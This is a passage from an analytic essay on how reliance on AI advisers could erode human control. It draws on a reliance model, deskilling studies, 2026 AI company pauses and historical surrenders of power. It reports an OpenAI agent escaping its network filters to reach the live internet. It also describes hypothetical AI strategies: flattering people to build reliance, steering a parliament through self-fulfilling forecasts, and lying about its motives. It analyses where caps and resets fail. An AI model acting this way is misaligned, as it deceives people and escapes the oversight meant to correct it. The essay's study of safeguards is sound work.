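The discount factor depends partly on decisions by the company that runs the AI, such as how long the AI remembers each user and whether training rewards it for approval months later. So the same AI could behave well in a short test but flatter people for months once it has a long memory. Building reliance is less worthwhile for the AI if that reliance fades. With a discount factor of 0.95, it is never worthwhile if reliance fades by 5 per cent or more each round, as it might with a minister who regularly goes back to checking the advice.

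### What a cap and a memory reset can do

A common safeguard is to check before launch that an AI can't do much harm by talking. In this model the check is nearly worthless, because an inspector could correctly certify that the minister follows none of the AI's advice on the first day, and 64 rounds later the minister would be following almost half of it. Oberman examines two safeguards that keep working after the launch.

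One option is a cap on the AI's influence, set from outside, that the AI can't remove by persuasion. For example, a ministry could require engineers to make four out of five switching decisions before they see the AI's recommendation, which would cap reliance at 20 per cent. In the example above, where the person faces the same choice in every round, they could secure at least 80 per cent of what they would get without the AI, whatever it said. The AI would still have an incentive to build reliance up to the cap.

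The cap protects people much less when one decision affects all the later ones. With a discount factor of 0.95, the general guarantee is useful only if the cap is below 5 per cent. In another of Oberman's examples, following one recommendation puts the person in a bad situation that they can never leave, and the AI repeats that recommendation every round. With a cap of 10 per cent, the person has an 88 per cent chance of following it at least once within 20 rounds.

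That example is uncomfortably close to a transfer of power, which is by definition hard to reverse. If an AI adviser needs people to agree only once, they can refuse its advice many times and still lose control. A ministry worried about losing its control room would therefore do better to rule out AI advice on whether to hand it over than to cap the share of all decisions that follow the AI.

The other safeguard is a memory reset, which periodically ends the relationship and returns reliance to its starting level. If the sessions are short enough, the AI gains nothing by building reliance, because it would lose the influence before it could benefit. But a reset doesn't limit how much influence the AI has within a session, and the starting level may be high. In the puzzle experiments, most people followed an AI's answer on the very first question. The minister would also still remember ten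 years of good forecasts after the AI's memory was deleted. Moving ministers to new jobs might come closer to a real reset, as long as the ministries don't all use the same AI.

Neither a cap nor a reset reopens a control room that has already closed. A cap also blocks good advice along with bad, and a reset erases what the AI has learned about the person's work. The officials who would have to enforce a cap probably use AI themselves, so they may come to see the cap as a nuisance. Oberman accepts that the guarantee covers one person's relationship with an AI and not a whole society's.

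### One rate of compliance for every decision

The main objection is that the model uses a single rate of compliance for all advice. The minister in the model is as likely to follow advice to close the control room as advice to start a power station at six in the morning. Critics and defenders of the takeover claim disagree about whether people comply less when the stakes are high, and the single rate rules this out by assumption. Oberman calls the single number a caricature and says that real trust varies by subject and task.

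Measuring how often a minister follows advice overall would not show whether the minister can still refuse either, because refusing one request to close the control room would barely change the average over 1,000 recommendations.

Reliance in the model also does not depend on how the advice turns out. In the numerical example, the AI recommends an option worth nothing to the person in every round, and reliance still grows. But real participants became less likely to follow their adviser when Jones and colleagues told them after each question that it had been wrong. Oberman ignores the quality of advice on purpose, because the aim is a guarantee that holds in the worst case. That is a sensible way to design a safeguard, but it makes the 47 per cent figure a poor forecast of what an actual minister would do.

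The model also leaves out a kind of independence in which people use advice without following it. For example, a driver whose app recommends an unusual turn may work out that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route, different from both the app's route and the one the driver had planned.

A better model would have a separate rate for high-stakes advice, set as a fraction of the routine rate. Oberman's conclusions apply to transfers of power if that fraction is one, but if it is zero, we can't infer from years of relying on forecasts whether the minister would sign the order. The experiments suggest that the fraction is somewhere in between. People often followed high-stakes personal advice in the study by Luettgau and colleagues, but those in the study by Park and colleagues refused far more often when an AI would act for them than when they would only consult it. Nobody seems to have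 followed the same people for years to see whether the fraction rises as they get used to an AI, as the takeover claim requires.

### Losing the skill to do without AI

The minister may want to refuse but find that the ministry can't manage without the AI. Oberman's model leaves this out because it assumes that people's unaided ability never changes. In practice, skills fade without use, even if the AI has no interest in weakening them.

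Some of the most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera while AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025 *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* published a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before the software arrived and in 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards.

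A fall of six percentage points in a few months is worrying, and chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But nobody assigned the examinations at random, so the patients in the later months may have had fewer adenomas, or the season may have made a difference. When it appeared, *Augmentation or erosion?* had found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI.

A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted how often each doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

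| | Before the AI | With the AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no detectable difference in either group's performance between before the AI was introduced and after it was removed.

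The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The margin of error in the Norwegian trial allows for a fall among experienced doctors from 28 to about 23 per cent, which is not far from the Polish result, but also for a rise to about 31 per cent. These doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so perhaps they never relied on it much and had little reason to lose their skill. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last stage, so we can learn little about them individually.

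Even the Polish result is fairly mild compared with what the energy minister could face. Those doctors could still do a colonoscopy without AI, though apparently less well, so they could have refused to use it and accepted worse results for a while. They also kept practising, because the software only marks spots on a screen and the doctor still has to steer the camera and examine the bowel. Engineers who watch an AI run the grid would get much less practice, and those who have left would get none. Neither study shows what happens after ten years with so little practice.

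A cap might slow the loss of skill if it makes engineers take some decisions unaided. A memory reset would not, because it affects only the AI's memory.

### When the cost of leaving becomes coercion

People can refuse an AI's next request and keep using the AI. A minister who refuses to close the control room, for example, can still use the AI's demand forecasts. Dependence on those forecasts pushes the minister to hand over more control only when refusing would also end the present arrangement, perhaps because the last engineers are about to retire or because somebody threatens to end it.

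The earlier formula for the minister's acceptance threshold can take this into account. If the gain G and the loss L are measured against carrying on as before, and refusing now has a cost of D, the threshold becomes

(L − D) / (G + L)

In the earlier example with a gain of 1 and a loss of 9, the threshold falls from 90 to 50 per cent if refusing brings a loss of 4. If refusing brings a loss of 9, signing is no worse than refusing, even if the minister is certain that the AI is unsafe.

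The calculation is the same whether refusing would already lead to harm or somebody is threatening to impose that harm. Coercion requires a threat to take away something the ministry could have expected to keep, so an AI that truthfully predicts blackouts, and would do nothing to cause them, is only giving a warning.

Some cases are harder to classify. If a supplier asks for a higher price after its contract runs out, this is usually just hard bargaining, because the ministry had no right to the old price. It looks more like coercion if the supplier had always renewed on the same terms and encouraged the ministry to dismiss its engineers on the understanding that it would keep doing so. If an AI already controls the power stations, its prediction of blackouts could be a warning or a threat, and the minister may be unable to tell which.

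Ukraine's dependence on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, shows how close reliance can be to handing over control. The Ukrainian army has relied on the service for communications since the Russian invasion of 2022. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators seeking a deal on Ukraine's minerals had raised the possibility of cutting off the country's access, after President Volodymyr Zelensky turned down an early proposal. Musk said the report was false. The following month he wrote that Ukraine's front line would collapse if he turned Starlink off, and then that he would never do so.

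Losing Starlink would have been disastrous for Ukraine even if nobody had raised the possibility. If Reuters was right, the negotiators used that danger as a threat. Musk later described the damage a shutoff would do and ruled one out, but a government that read his remarks would still have good reason to stay on friendly terms with him. The reported threat came from the supplier's government, not the supplier, so a ministry also needs to know who else could order its AI company to stop the service.

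Ukraine turned down the early proposal for a minerals agreement and signed one on easier terms that April, which shows that a government can depend heavily on a supplier and still refuse a first demand. Many things besides Starlink affected the negotiations, so the outcome can't show how much any threat achieved.

A contract or a law can forbid a supplier to cut off a ministry's AI service during a dispute, and a copy of the software on the ministry's own computers would make a threat to do so less frightening. Neither helps if the ministry is afraid of the AI itself and nobody else can run the grid. The ministry then needs engineers who have kept in practice at running the grid themselves, and they would also weaken a supplier's threats.

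### The AI companies that stopped in 2026

Few organisations rely on AI as much as the companies that make it. AI writes most of the code at OpenAI and Anthropic and does a growing share of their research. Even so, both companies stopped or delayed important work in the autumn of 2026.

On 20 September, an AI agent in a training exercise at OpenAI found a gap in the network's filters, got onto the live internet and used a public chatbot. It was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company admitting that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, while it checked the repair and looked for other gaps.

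OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says the pause ended on 1 October. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the agent's access to a configuration error. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that this was the company's second pause in development in three months.

OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported on 28 September. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

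*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces an announcement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, although no incident had prompted the delay. It did so mainly to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights (the files someone would need to run it).

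These decisions count against the idea that heavy reliance on AI soon makes stopping impossible. OpenAI's pause is the best evidence because it covered the use of tools. Staff presumably had to work without their most capable agents for up to 11 days, although they could still use weaker ones. Anthropic's delay required less of its staff, because it only postponed an upgrade while the company's existing models kept running.

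The companies may have acted against their own commercial interests by pausing, but no AI is reported to have advised them against it, so as far as outsiders know, they did not override a recommendation. The pauses are evidence about dependence, but very little evidence about whether the same executives would refuse an AI that gave them good reasons to carry on.

The pauses were also short. An organisation can hide much of its dependence for 11 days by postponing work it can't do without AI, as a hospital can postpone operations during a strike. In a six-month pause, the postponed work would have come due, and the staff would have found out how much of it they could still do themselves.

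Rivalry seems to limit the length of a pause at least as much as reliance does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also calls stopping or pausing AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He would presumably hold that view even if nobody at Anthropic had ever relied on AI advice.

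OpenAI also had unusually clear evidence that an agent had gone somewhere it was not supposed to go, and people found out while they could still stop it. The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* never gets such evidence about Agent-5. Since the pause, OpenAI has introduced a system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order, which makes stopping easier once somebody has decided to stop. But the company also uses its strongest models to keep testing the barriers that contain them, so the people who would give the order may depend partly on those models to know when to give it.

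An energy ministry could test itself more thoroughly than this, and fairly cheaply. Several times a year, unannounced, it could have its engineers run one district without the AI for a week to see whether they still had the skill to manage alone. In a simulator, auditors could add a harmful recommendation, with a convincing explanation, to the AI's usual ones and see whether anyone turned it down, which would show whether the engineers still checked what they were told.

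## Comparing past cases in which leaders and parliaments gave up power

No parliament has yet had to decide whether to hand its powers to an AI. In the nearest historical cases, elected members voted to give almost all of their power to a government led by one man. The German Reichstag did this for Adolf Hitler in March 1933, and the French National Assembly for Marshal Philippe Pétain in July 1940. Members could legally have refused both times, and some did.

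### The German vote of March 1933

Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, leading a coalition of Nazis and conservatives. After a fire at the parliament building a month later, an emergency decree restricted basic rights, and the police and Nazi paramilitaries used it to pursue political opponents. The government then asked for an Enabling Act, which would let it make laws for four years without parliament, including laws that departed from the constitution. To pass, the Act needed two-thirds of the votes cast, with at least two-thirds of all members present.

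The Enabling Act passed on 23 March 1933 by 444 votes to 94. The government had shut out all 81 Communist members. Of the 120 Social Democrats, 26 were under arrest or had fled abroad. The other 94 came and voted no, although paramilitaries had surrounded the opera house where the Reichstag was meeting. The Nazi leadership also sent SS men inside, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Spectators cheer as Hitler leaves for the Reichstag*.

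The arrests alone do not explain the result. The Act would have had its two-thirds majority even if the Communists had voted, according to a fact sheet from the German parliament, Deutscher Bundestag's *Das „Ermächtigungsgesetz“ vom 23. März 1933*. It would also have passed with the 26 missing Social Democrats voting, because 444 votes is still about 69 per cent of 645. The government got its majority from members who were in the chamber and could have voted no, above all the 72 from the Centre Party, which represented Catholics. Even with the Communists gone, Hitler was 31 votes short until the Centre agreed, according to German History in Documents and Images' *The Enabling Act (March 24, 1933)*.

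We know a lot about what the Centre's members were thinking because Morsey (2010) published their minutes and some of their letters in *Das »Ermächtigungsgesetz« vom 24. März 1933*. Their leader, the priest Ludwig Kaas, went to see Hitler with two colleagues the day before the vote.

| What the Centre wanted | What Hitler told Kaas on 22 March | What he told the Reichstag on 23 March |
|---|---|---|
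| A say for the president over new laws | He would give way if the president objected | The president's rights would stay as they were |
| A committee to examine new laws | Yes, but without Marxists | No promise |
| Protection for churches and church schools | He would not use the Act on these matters | The churches would keep their rights and their influence in schools |
| Security for judges | He would leave their position alone | They would stay in office, but had to be "elastic" in their verdicts |
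| Survival of the German states | He would not touch them | The government did not intend to abolish them |

Hitler also told Kaas that if the Act failed, he would declare a state of emergency and carry out his measures anyway, which made refusing look useless as well as dangerous.

On the morning of the vote, Kaas told his colleagues that they had to preserve their soul, but that refusing would have unpleasant consequences for the party. He would not recommend either course. Heinrich Brüning, who had been chancellor until the previous year, called the Act the most monstrous thing anyone had ever demanded of a parliament. He pointed out that they had no guarantee the government would keep its promises, and said he could hardly bring himself to vote yes, but he and the rest of his party did.

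The Centre had expected a letter from Hitler confirming his promises, but it never came. He broke most of them, and the Centre dissolved itself that July. The Act had a four-year limit, but a Reichstag made up entirely of Nazis extended it in 1937 and 1939, and Hitler extended it himself in 1943.

Inducement, coercion and deception all played a part, the last because Hitler made promises he did not keep. But some members understood what the vote meant. Wiedemann, a member of the Bavarian People's Party, wrote to his wife the day before that it amounted to signing one's own death sentence, and that the new rulers would not give up power again soon. His party voted yes. Reinhold Maier, from a small liberal party, told his wife that the Weimar state was "buried", and he voted yes too.

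Reliance, in the sense used here, explains very little of the German case. Brüning checked what Hitler was offering, found it worthless and approved the handover of power anyway. The case therefore shows that people may hand over power to someone they distrust, but it doesn't show whether trust alone would make them do it.

Earlier enabling acts did have something like a track record, though, since parliament had passed six between 1919 and 1923 and the republic had survived them all. Morsey thinks these acts, together with 136 emergency decrees from the same years, had accustomed Germans to seeing parliament bypassed. But the earlier governments had not been trying to end the republic, so that record was a poor guide to what Hitler would do.

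### The French vote of July 1940

Germany defeated France in six weeks in May and June 1940. Pétain, an 84-year-old hero of the First World War, became head of the government and signed an armistice on 22 June. His deputy, Pierre Laval, wanted to replace the republic with an authoritarian regime, and the government called parliament to meet in Vichy. On 10 July, the government put to the vote a bill that would give it full powers to issue a new constitution under Pétain's authority.

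*Political Dynasties in Defense of Democracy* (Lacroix, Méon and Oosterlinck, 2023), which draws on the official record, reports 569 votes in favour, 80 against and 20 abstentions. Only 669 of the 847 members took part. Some of the others were prisoners of war, had died in the fighting or couldn't reach Vichy. Chemins de mémoire's *10 July 1940* adds that the government excluded members who had sailed to North Africa on the ship *Massilia*, and that the Communists had already lost their seats after the pact between Germany and the Soviet Union. As in Germany, the absences did not decide the result, because the bill would still have passed by 569 votes to 258 if all 178 missing members had voted no.

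Members had reason to be afraid. General Maxime Weygand, the defence minister, said on 4 July that the country had to be cleaned of the people who had led it to this point. There were rumours of a military coup, and Laval spoke of labour camps. On the day of the vote, military police surrounded the casino where the members met, officially to protect them.

They also had little chance to organise. Their parties had collapsed, fewer than 300 of them had arrived by two days before the vote, and nobody saw a draft of the bill until 9 July.

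It is harder to say what they expected to happen next. Laval had told them he wanted an "alignment with totalitarian states", so Lacroix and colleagues think very few can have been fooled. Newspapers were also describing the change as permanent. But the bill promised that the nation would ratify the new constitution, and a report of 11 July in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, expected a referendum, which was never held. Pétain exceeded his mandate the day after the vote, according to *The opera house* on the site Vichy 1939-1945. The historian Richard Vinen, quoted in *The Eighty (Vichy France)* on Kris Yotam's wiki, says that the implications of supporting Pétain "were not clear" that July. He gives the example of Joseph Laniel, who voted yes and later became a leading member of the Resistance.

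Some members hoped to give Pétain power while keeping some control over it. A group of 38 senators, all veterans of the First World War, proposed that he draft a constitution under the supervision of parliamentary committees. *A Positive Effect of Political Dynasties* (Lacroix, Méon and Oosterlinck, 2019), an earlier version of their study, reports that another 27 members signed a declaration against dismantling the republic at all. Only 18 signed a declaration calling for a "new authoritarian order".

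Pétain is a better test of reliance than Hitler, because he had an excellent reputation. Once Lacroix and colleagues allowed for party, age and other differences, veterans were more likely than other members to vote against giving him power to write a constitution. If a good record makes people hand over power, we might expect the men who had served in his war to be the most willing. His reputation may still have won over members who had never fought, and veterans may have had other reasons to object. But his record was in commanding armies, and perhaps the veterans were better at seeing that this did not qualify him to write a constitution.

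Nor did defeat force the French to end the republic. Germany invaded Belgium and the Netherlands that spring too, and both kept their constitutions.

### Why members voted against their own views

Both votes are puzzling because so many members approved something they seem not to have wanted. The 1936 election had given the French lower house a left-wing majority, and some of those who voted yes left the chamber in tears. In *Ruling Oneself Out*, the sociologist Ivan Ermakoff (2008) compares the two cases in detail. Common explanations are that members gave in to threats, that they misjudged the consequences, or that they had come to share the ideas of the people they were voting for. Ermakoff finds each of these three explanations incomplete or misleading.

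The evidence above suggests why. The Social Democrats faced worse threats than the Centre, yet all those who could attend voted no. Wiedemann did not misjudge the consequences. Ideology mattered in France, where the left and centre were more likely than the right to oppose Pétain, but most of the members who supported him belonged to democratic parties.

Ermakoff's own explanation is that members facing danger and uncertainty looked to one another to decide what to do, which he calls collective alignment. As a simplified example, suppose 70 members of a 100-member parliament dislike a bill, but each will vote no only if at least 30 others do. If they all expect fewer than 30 colleagues to vote no, nobody does, and the bill passes unanimously. If they all expect at least 30, all 70 vote no and it fails. The members' opinions and the threats they face are the same in both cases, and only their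 expectations of one another differ.

This fits the Centre's meeting quite well. Kaas refused to say how he thought members should vote, so those with doubts could only look to colleagues who also had doubts. In Vichy, members had hardly any party leaders to follow. Only Laval had a definite plan, and VoxEU (2020), a short account by Lacroix and his colleagues, suggests that his scheming gave members something to agree on.

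It also helps explain who refused. Lacroix and colleagues looked at members from political families whose founder had defended democracy. Of the 57 who voted or abstained, 12 (21 per cent) voted no, compared with 11 per cent of members with no politicians in the family. Most of the refusals came from those who had spent less time in parliament and had stronger ties outside it. Presumably they cared less about what their colleagues were doing. But this finding is based on the votes of only 12 people, and the researchers couldn't observe what they had learned at home.

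Three reviewers challenged Ermakoff, who summarises their points in a reply, *Motives and Alignments* (2010). Ari Adut drew attention to coercion in July 1940, when many members expected retaliation, and thought the book should not play down opportunism, since some members may have voted yes to get jobs under the new regime. The reviewers' comments also raised doubts about how much the theory can explain, since the processes it describes can end in different ways. One reviewer, John R. Hall, wrote in *Abdication, Collective Alignment, and the Problem of Directionality* (2010) that such a vote closes off any path back to constitutional rule.

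Adut's point about retaliation seems right, but it is compatible with Ermakoff's account. In the example with 100 members, people wait for 30 others because standing out alone is dangerous. If it were safe, the 70 would vote no. Threats alone don't settle the outcome, but without them members have much less reason to look to one another. The question about outcomes is harder to answer, because if members who look to one another can end up on either side, something else has to explain why both parliaments voted yes. One obvious possible explanation is that the governments asking for power also controlled the police and the timing of the vote.

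An AI adviser could use this kind of uncertainty without lying. Suppose every member of a parliament asks the same AI how the others will vote on a transfer of power, and it tells them all that the bill will pass easily. If they believe it, those who dislike the bill give up and it does pass easily, so the forecast is accurate only because they believed it. A forecast of 70 refusals would have come true as well. An AI that could choose between these two forecasts could therefore choose the result, and nobody checking its record afterwards would find a mistake. But this would work only on members who already had some reason to fear being in a small minority.

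### Sejanus and the emperor who trusted him

A single ruler may be easier for an adviser to win over than a parliament with many members. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues this in his 2024 book *Nexus*. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, he calls dictators the weakest spot in "humanity's anti-AI shield". In a passage reposted by Newwz Space, he writes that an AI could most easily seize power by "ingratiating itself with some paranoid Tiberius". In an interview, Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he says that an AI that learned to manipulate the American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the media.

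Sejanus, the commander of the imperial bodyguard, ingratiated himself with Tiberius, who was emperor of Rome from AD 14 to 37. Tiberius left Rome in AD 26 and soon settled on the island of Capri. The Roman historian Tacitus writes that Sejanus had encouraged him to go. Sejanus would then decide who could see the emperor, and soldiers would carry most of the letters. For several years Tiberius learned much of what he knew about Rome through Sejanus. Sejanus's rivals, including members of the emperor's family, ended up in exile or prison. By AD 31, Sejanus shared the consulship, Rome's highest regular office, with the emperor.

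Sejanus fell from power in a single day that October. Cassius Dio, a historian writing about two centuries later, says that Tiberius secretly gave command of the guard to another officer, Macro, and sent a long letter to be read to the Senate. Sejanus attended expecting to be given new powers. The letter began harmlessly, but at the end Tiberius ordered his arrest. As its meaning became clear, the senators sitting near Sejanus moved away from him, and he was dead by the evening.

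Sejanus's rise supports Harari's argument, because he controlled most of what a ruler saw and used that control to remove anyone who might have contradicted him. But he also commanded thousands of soldiers in the capital, so it is hard to know how far access alone would have taken him.

Sejanus's fall supports the critics. A ruler suspicious enough to believe stories about his own family may also believe stories about his adviser. According to Josephus, another ancient historian, Tiberius's sister-in-law Antonia sent him a letter of warning by a trusted slave. If so, Sejanus did not block every letter to the emperor. When Tiberius decided to act, the guards obeyed him rather than Sejanus, their commander, so he had kept effective control over the soldiers who mattered most.

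An AI might do better than Sejanus on both counts. If it handled all of a ruler's messages, a letter like Antonia's might never arrive, and if it also ran the army's drones, there might be no commander like Macro to take over. But running the drones would require an earlier transfer of power, and handling all the messages would come close to requiring one. A dictator who still had a few human guards and was able to hear from them could dismiss an AI adviser much as Tiberius dismissed Sejanus, without asking a court or parliament for permission.

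The two parliamentary votes also make Harari's contrast between dictatorships and democracies look too reassuring. The Reichstag had hundreds of members, and the president could have objected, but he had accepted the Act in advance. Giving many people a vote protects a country only if they decide more or less independently. Harari could fairly reply that German democracy had already broken down by March 1933, and that nobody had arrested the opposition in his American example.

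### How far an AI adviser resembles these cases

The biggest difference between these cases and an AI adviser with no formal power is that Hitler, Laval and Sejanus all had armed men nearby. If the AI told members of parliament, as Hitler told Kaas, that the measures would go ahead whatever they decided, that would be only a warning, unless the AI already ran the police. Both parliaments also gave up nearly everything in a single vote, unlike the states in Fearon's model, which concede a little land at a time. If a parliament handed over one ministry a year, no single vote would be as obviously dangerous as the one on 23 March 1933.

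Historians also write far more books about parliaments that gave up power than about those that refused. Ermakoff, for example, studied two that surrendered. If 18 others had faced a similar demand and refused, those two surrenders would look exactly as they do now. We can therefore learn from these cases how people come to give up power, but not how often they do. Some countries get power back after lending it out, as Germany did after each of its six earlier enabling acts.

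Finally, none of these people depended on an adviser for most of their thinking. Even Tiberius, who came closest, still wrote his own letter. Brüning read the Act, talked to equally worried colleagues, and understood for himself what it meant. His understanding did not change his vote, which suggests that keeping officials able to think for themselves will not be enough to stop them giving up power. But the 94 Social Democrats and the 80 in Vichy who voted no had also worked out for themselves what they were being asked to approve. If they had learned about the bill only from an adviser promoting it, some might never have found a reason to oppose it.

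## Deciding which steps still need deception, threats or force

Brüning understood the Enabling Act and voted for it anyway, so people's understanding of a transfer of power doesn't fully explain why they approve it. Their approval also depends on what they would lose by refusing and whether refusing would stop the transfer. We can use these factors to sort the steps of a takeover into three groups.

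| What the step needs | What the approver sees | Examples from the electricity grid |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance could be enough | A good record and little or no loss | Following the AI's forecasts, letting it approve its own software updates, retiring one team of engineers |
| Deception or inducement as well | A loss, unless the AI hides it or somebody offers something in return | Closing the control room after a trial in which the AI cut power to a hospital, or abolishing the ministry |
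| Force, or nobody's approval | The loss of everything they have | Cutting off a government that is trying to shut the AI down |

Misalignment makes it hard to say when reliance is enough. In a takeover by a misaligned AI, everyone who approves a step wrongly believes that the AI is on their side. If behaving well in order to seem trustworthy counts as deception, then by definition reliance alone can never be enough for any step in such a takeover. It is more useful to count reliance as enough if the AI told no lies, rigged no tests and removed no evidence. Sharma and colleagues similarly argue that whether deferring to an AI disempowers an individual depends on whether it distorts that person's beliefs, values or actions.

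A single question can make deception necessary. If the minister asks the AI whether it has its own reasons for wanting the control room closed, a misaligned AI has to lie, dodge the question or reveal that it does. But people who rely on an adviser are probably the least likely to ask.

Whether a step still needs deception, threats or force also depends on who has to approve it. For example, a minister who is about to retire has much less to lose by abolishing the ministry.

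### Why nobody knowingly approves the end of their own control

Suppose the minister knows that an order will permanently end human control of the grid, and that the AI's aims conflict with theirs. The probability that the AI is safe, in the earlier formula, is then zero. Signing can only bring the loss, so the minister refuses, however low their acceptance threshold. A better record can't help the AI, because the record was only evidence of whether the AI was safe, and the minister now knows it isn't. The same reasoning applies to a step that would kill the person approving it.

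People do sign away control without thinking it is good for them. Wiedemann compared accepting the Enabling Act to signing one's own death sentence, but his party voted for it while armed men surrounded the building. Refusing can look at least as bad as signing when people are threatened or can no longer manage without the AI. Rival leaders who automate their armies may accept a large risk of losing everything, but they are gambling on a good outcome and would refuse if they knew their own AI was misaligned.

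Some people, such as Altman, would be glad to hand over control, though presumably not to an AI they knew to have hostile aims. A few may think that AI should rule regardless of its aims. One of them could give a single approval, but a takeover that required many approvals would also need some from people who disagree.

By the last steps, however, the AI may not need anyone's consent. Writing in Scientific American in 2025, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND listed four things an AI would need to wipe out humanity. It would have to make extinction its aim, gain control of the physical systems that could cause it, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and carry on without people to support it. Vermeer's team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing.

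*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply by the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that killing people is easy for anyone who already controls them. An AI in that position could invent a reason and order a small group to build weapons, and it would have billions of years to finish. This is plausible, but it assumes people have already lost control. Their earlier approvals might, as in *AI 2027*, have given the AI so much control that it no longer needed permission.

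### Losing influence without a final seizure

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence without any AI seizing power. Governments look after their citizens partly because voters can remove them and partly because they need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Workers have received about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century. If AI did most of the work, a government could live on taxes from AI companies, much as some states live on oil, and would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones meant.

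No AI has to plan this transfer of power, and nobody approves it as a whole. Employers, ministers and consumers each approve something useful, and those who hold back fall behind. Advice plays a fairly small part, since a firm may replace its accountants with software just to save money.

Making the loss of control permanent is harder. Kulveit and colleagues note that people have always had revolution as a last resort, and that soldiers and police can refuse orders. They expect AI to weaken both checks by predicting unrest and replacing the people who might disobey. But a state that used automated police to stop its citizens from regaining influence would be using coercion. So in this account, the loss of control needs no final seizure of power, but making it permanent may still require force.

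*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also distinguishes delegation from permanent disempowerment. People who delegate decisions to AI may still have real decision rights, alternatives to the AI and institutions that can change the arrangement. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment therefore has to explain how people would lose each of these.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it. The society they describe slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". Jedlička expects people to organise for and against AI before it can replace them, because people act on what they expect as well as on what has already happened, as when a healthy bank fails because its customers believe it will.

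Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice the problem and work together to stop it. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, so protections in one area would come under pressure from the others. This explains why opposition might fail, but doesn't show that it would. Jedlička's bank example can also be used to argue for either outcome. People who expect to lose their jobs may organise early, while people who think AI control is inevitable may not resist it.

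Institutions can slow the process even when nobody in them opposes it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set more by people and organisations than by what AI can do. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. An order to close the control room might need a regulator's approval, a budget and a court ruling, and an election might come first. The race ending of *AI 2027* allows very little time for any of this.

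But a regulator that takes three years may still say yes, and a patient AI may lose little by waiting. Kapoor and colleagues also criticise resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and want faster drug testing. Similar reforms elsewhere could remove some of the delays that protect a control room. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. For the grid, that would mean keeping the ability to run it by hand, so that the minister could reverse a bad decision.

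### How much power the AI would need

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) discusses the work of Kulveit and colleagues alongside *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, by the philosopher Adam Bales. Bales sets gradual change aside and asks what would happen if AI systems seized power.

An AI can gain power without anyone losing it. If it invents a cheaper way to mine copper, for example, it becomes richer, and people may also have more copper. So anyone who predicts that people will be disempowered has to say what those people would lose. Bales describes three possibilities.

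- Domination means that AI systems exercise illegitimate power over people.
- Incapacitation means that people can no longer get what they need to build good lives.
- Disenfranchisement means that people no longer influence the course of civilisation.

People could lose their say over most of civilisation and still live well. In one of Bales's examples, AI systems control the rest of the galaxy while people keep most of the Earth's resources. It is easier to imagine people agreeing to this than to an arrangement that leaves them without food.

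Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment require AI systems to be extremely powerful, and that the arguments for expecting such power are speculative. These arguments typically depend on some AI systems having goals on a vast scale, being far more capable than people, and doing better by force than by trade. They may also depend on people voluntarily handing these systems a great deal of power. So reliance could help make an AI strong enough to use force later, even if nobody would agree to it.

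A strong AI might still prefer to trade, because people could fight back with the help of other AI systems and even the winner of a war suffers losses. Buying human labour might be safer than seizing it. An AI far stronger than people might have no reason to control them, because it would neither need their work nor fear their resistance. It could still harm them by taking the resources they live on.

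Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* gives reasons why bargaining between people and an AI might fail. People would struggle to measure what an AI could do or understand how it worked, and the two sides might interpret the same information differently. Each side would also have trouble making promises that the other could trust. A minister faces this problem of trust when an AI promises a well-paid post after the ministry has gone.

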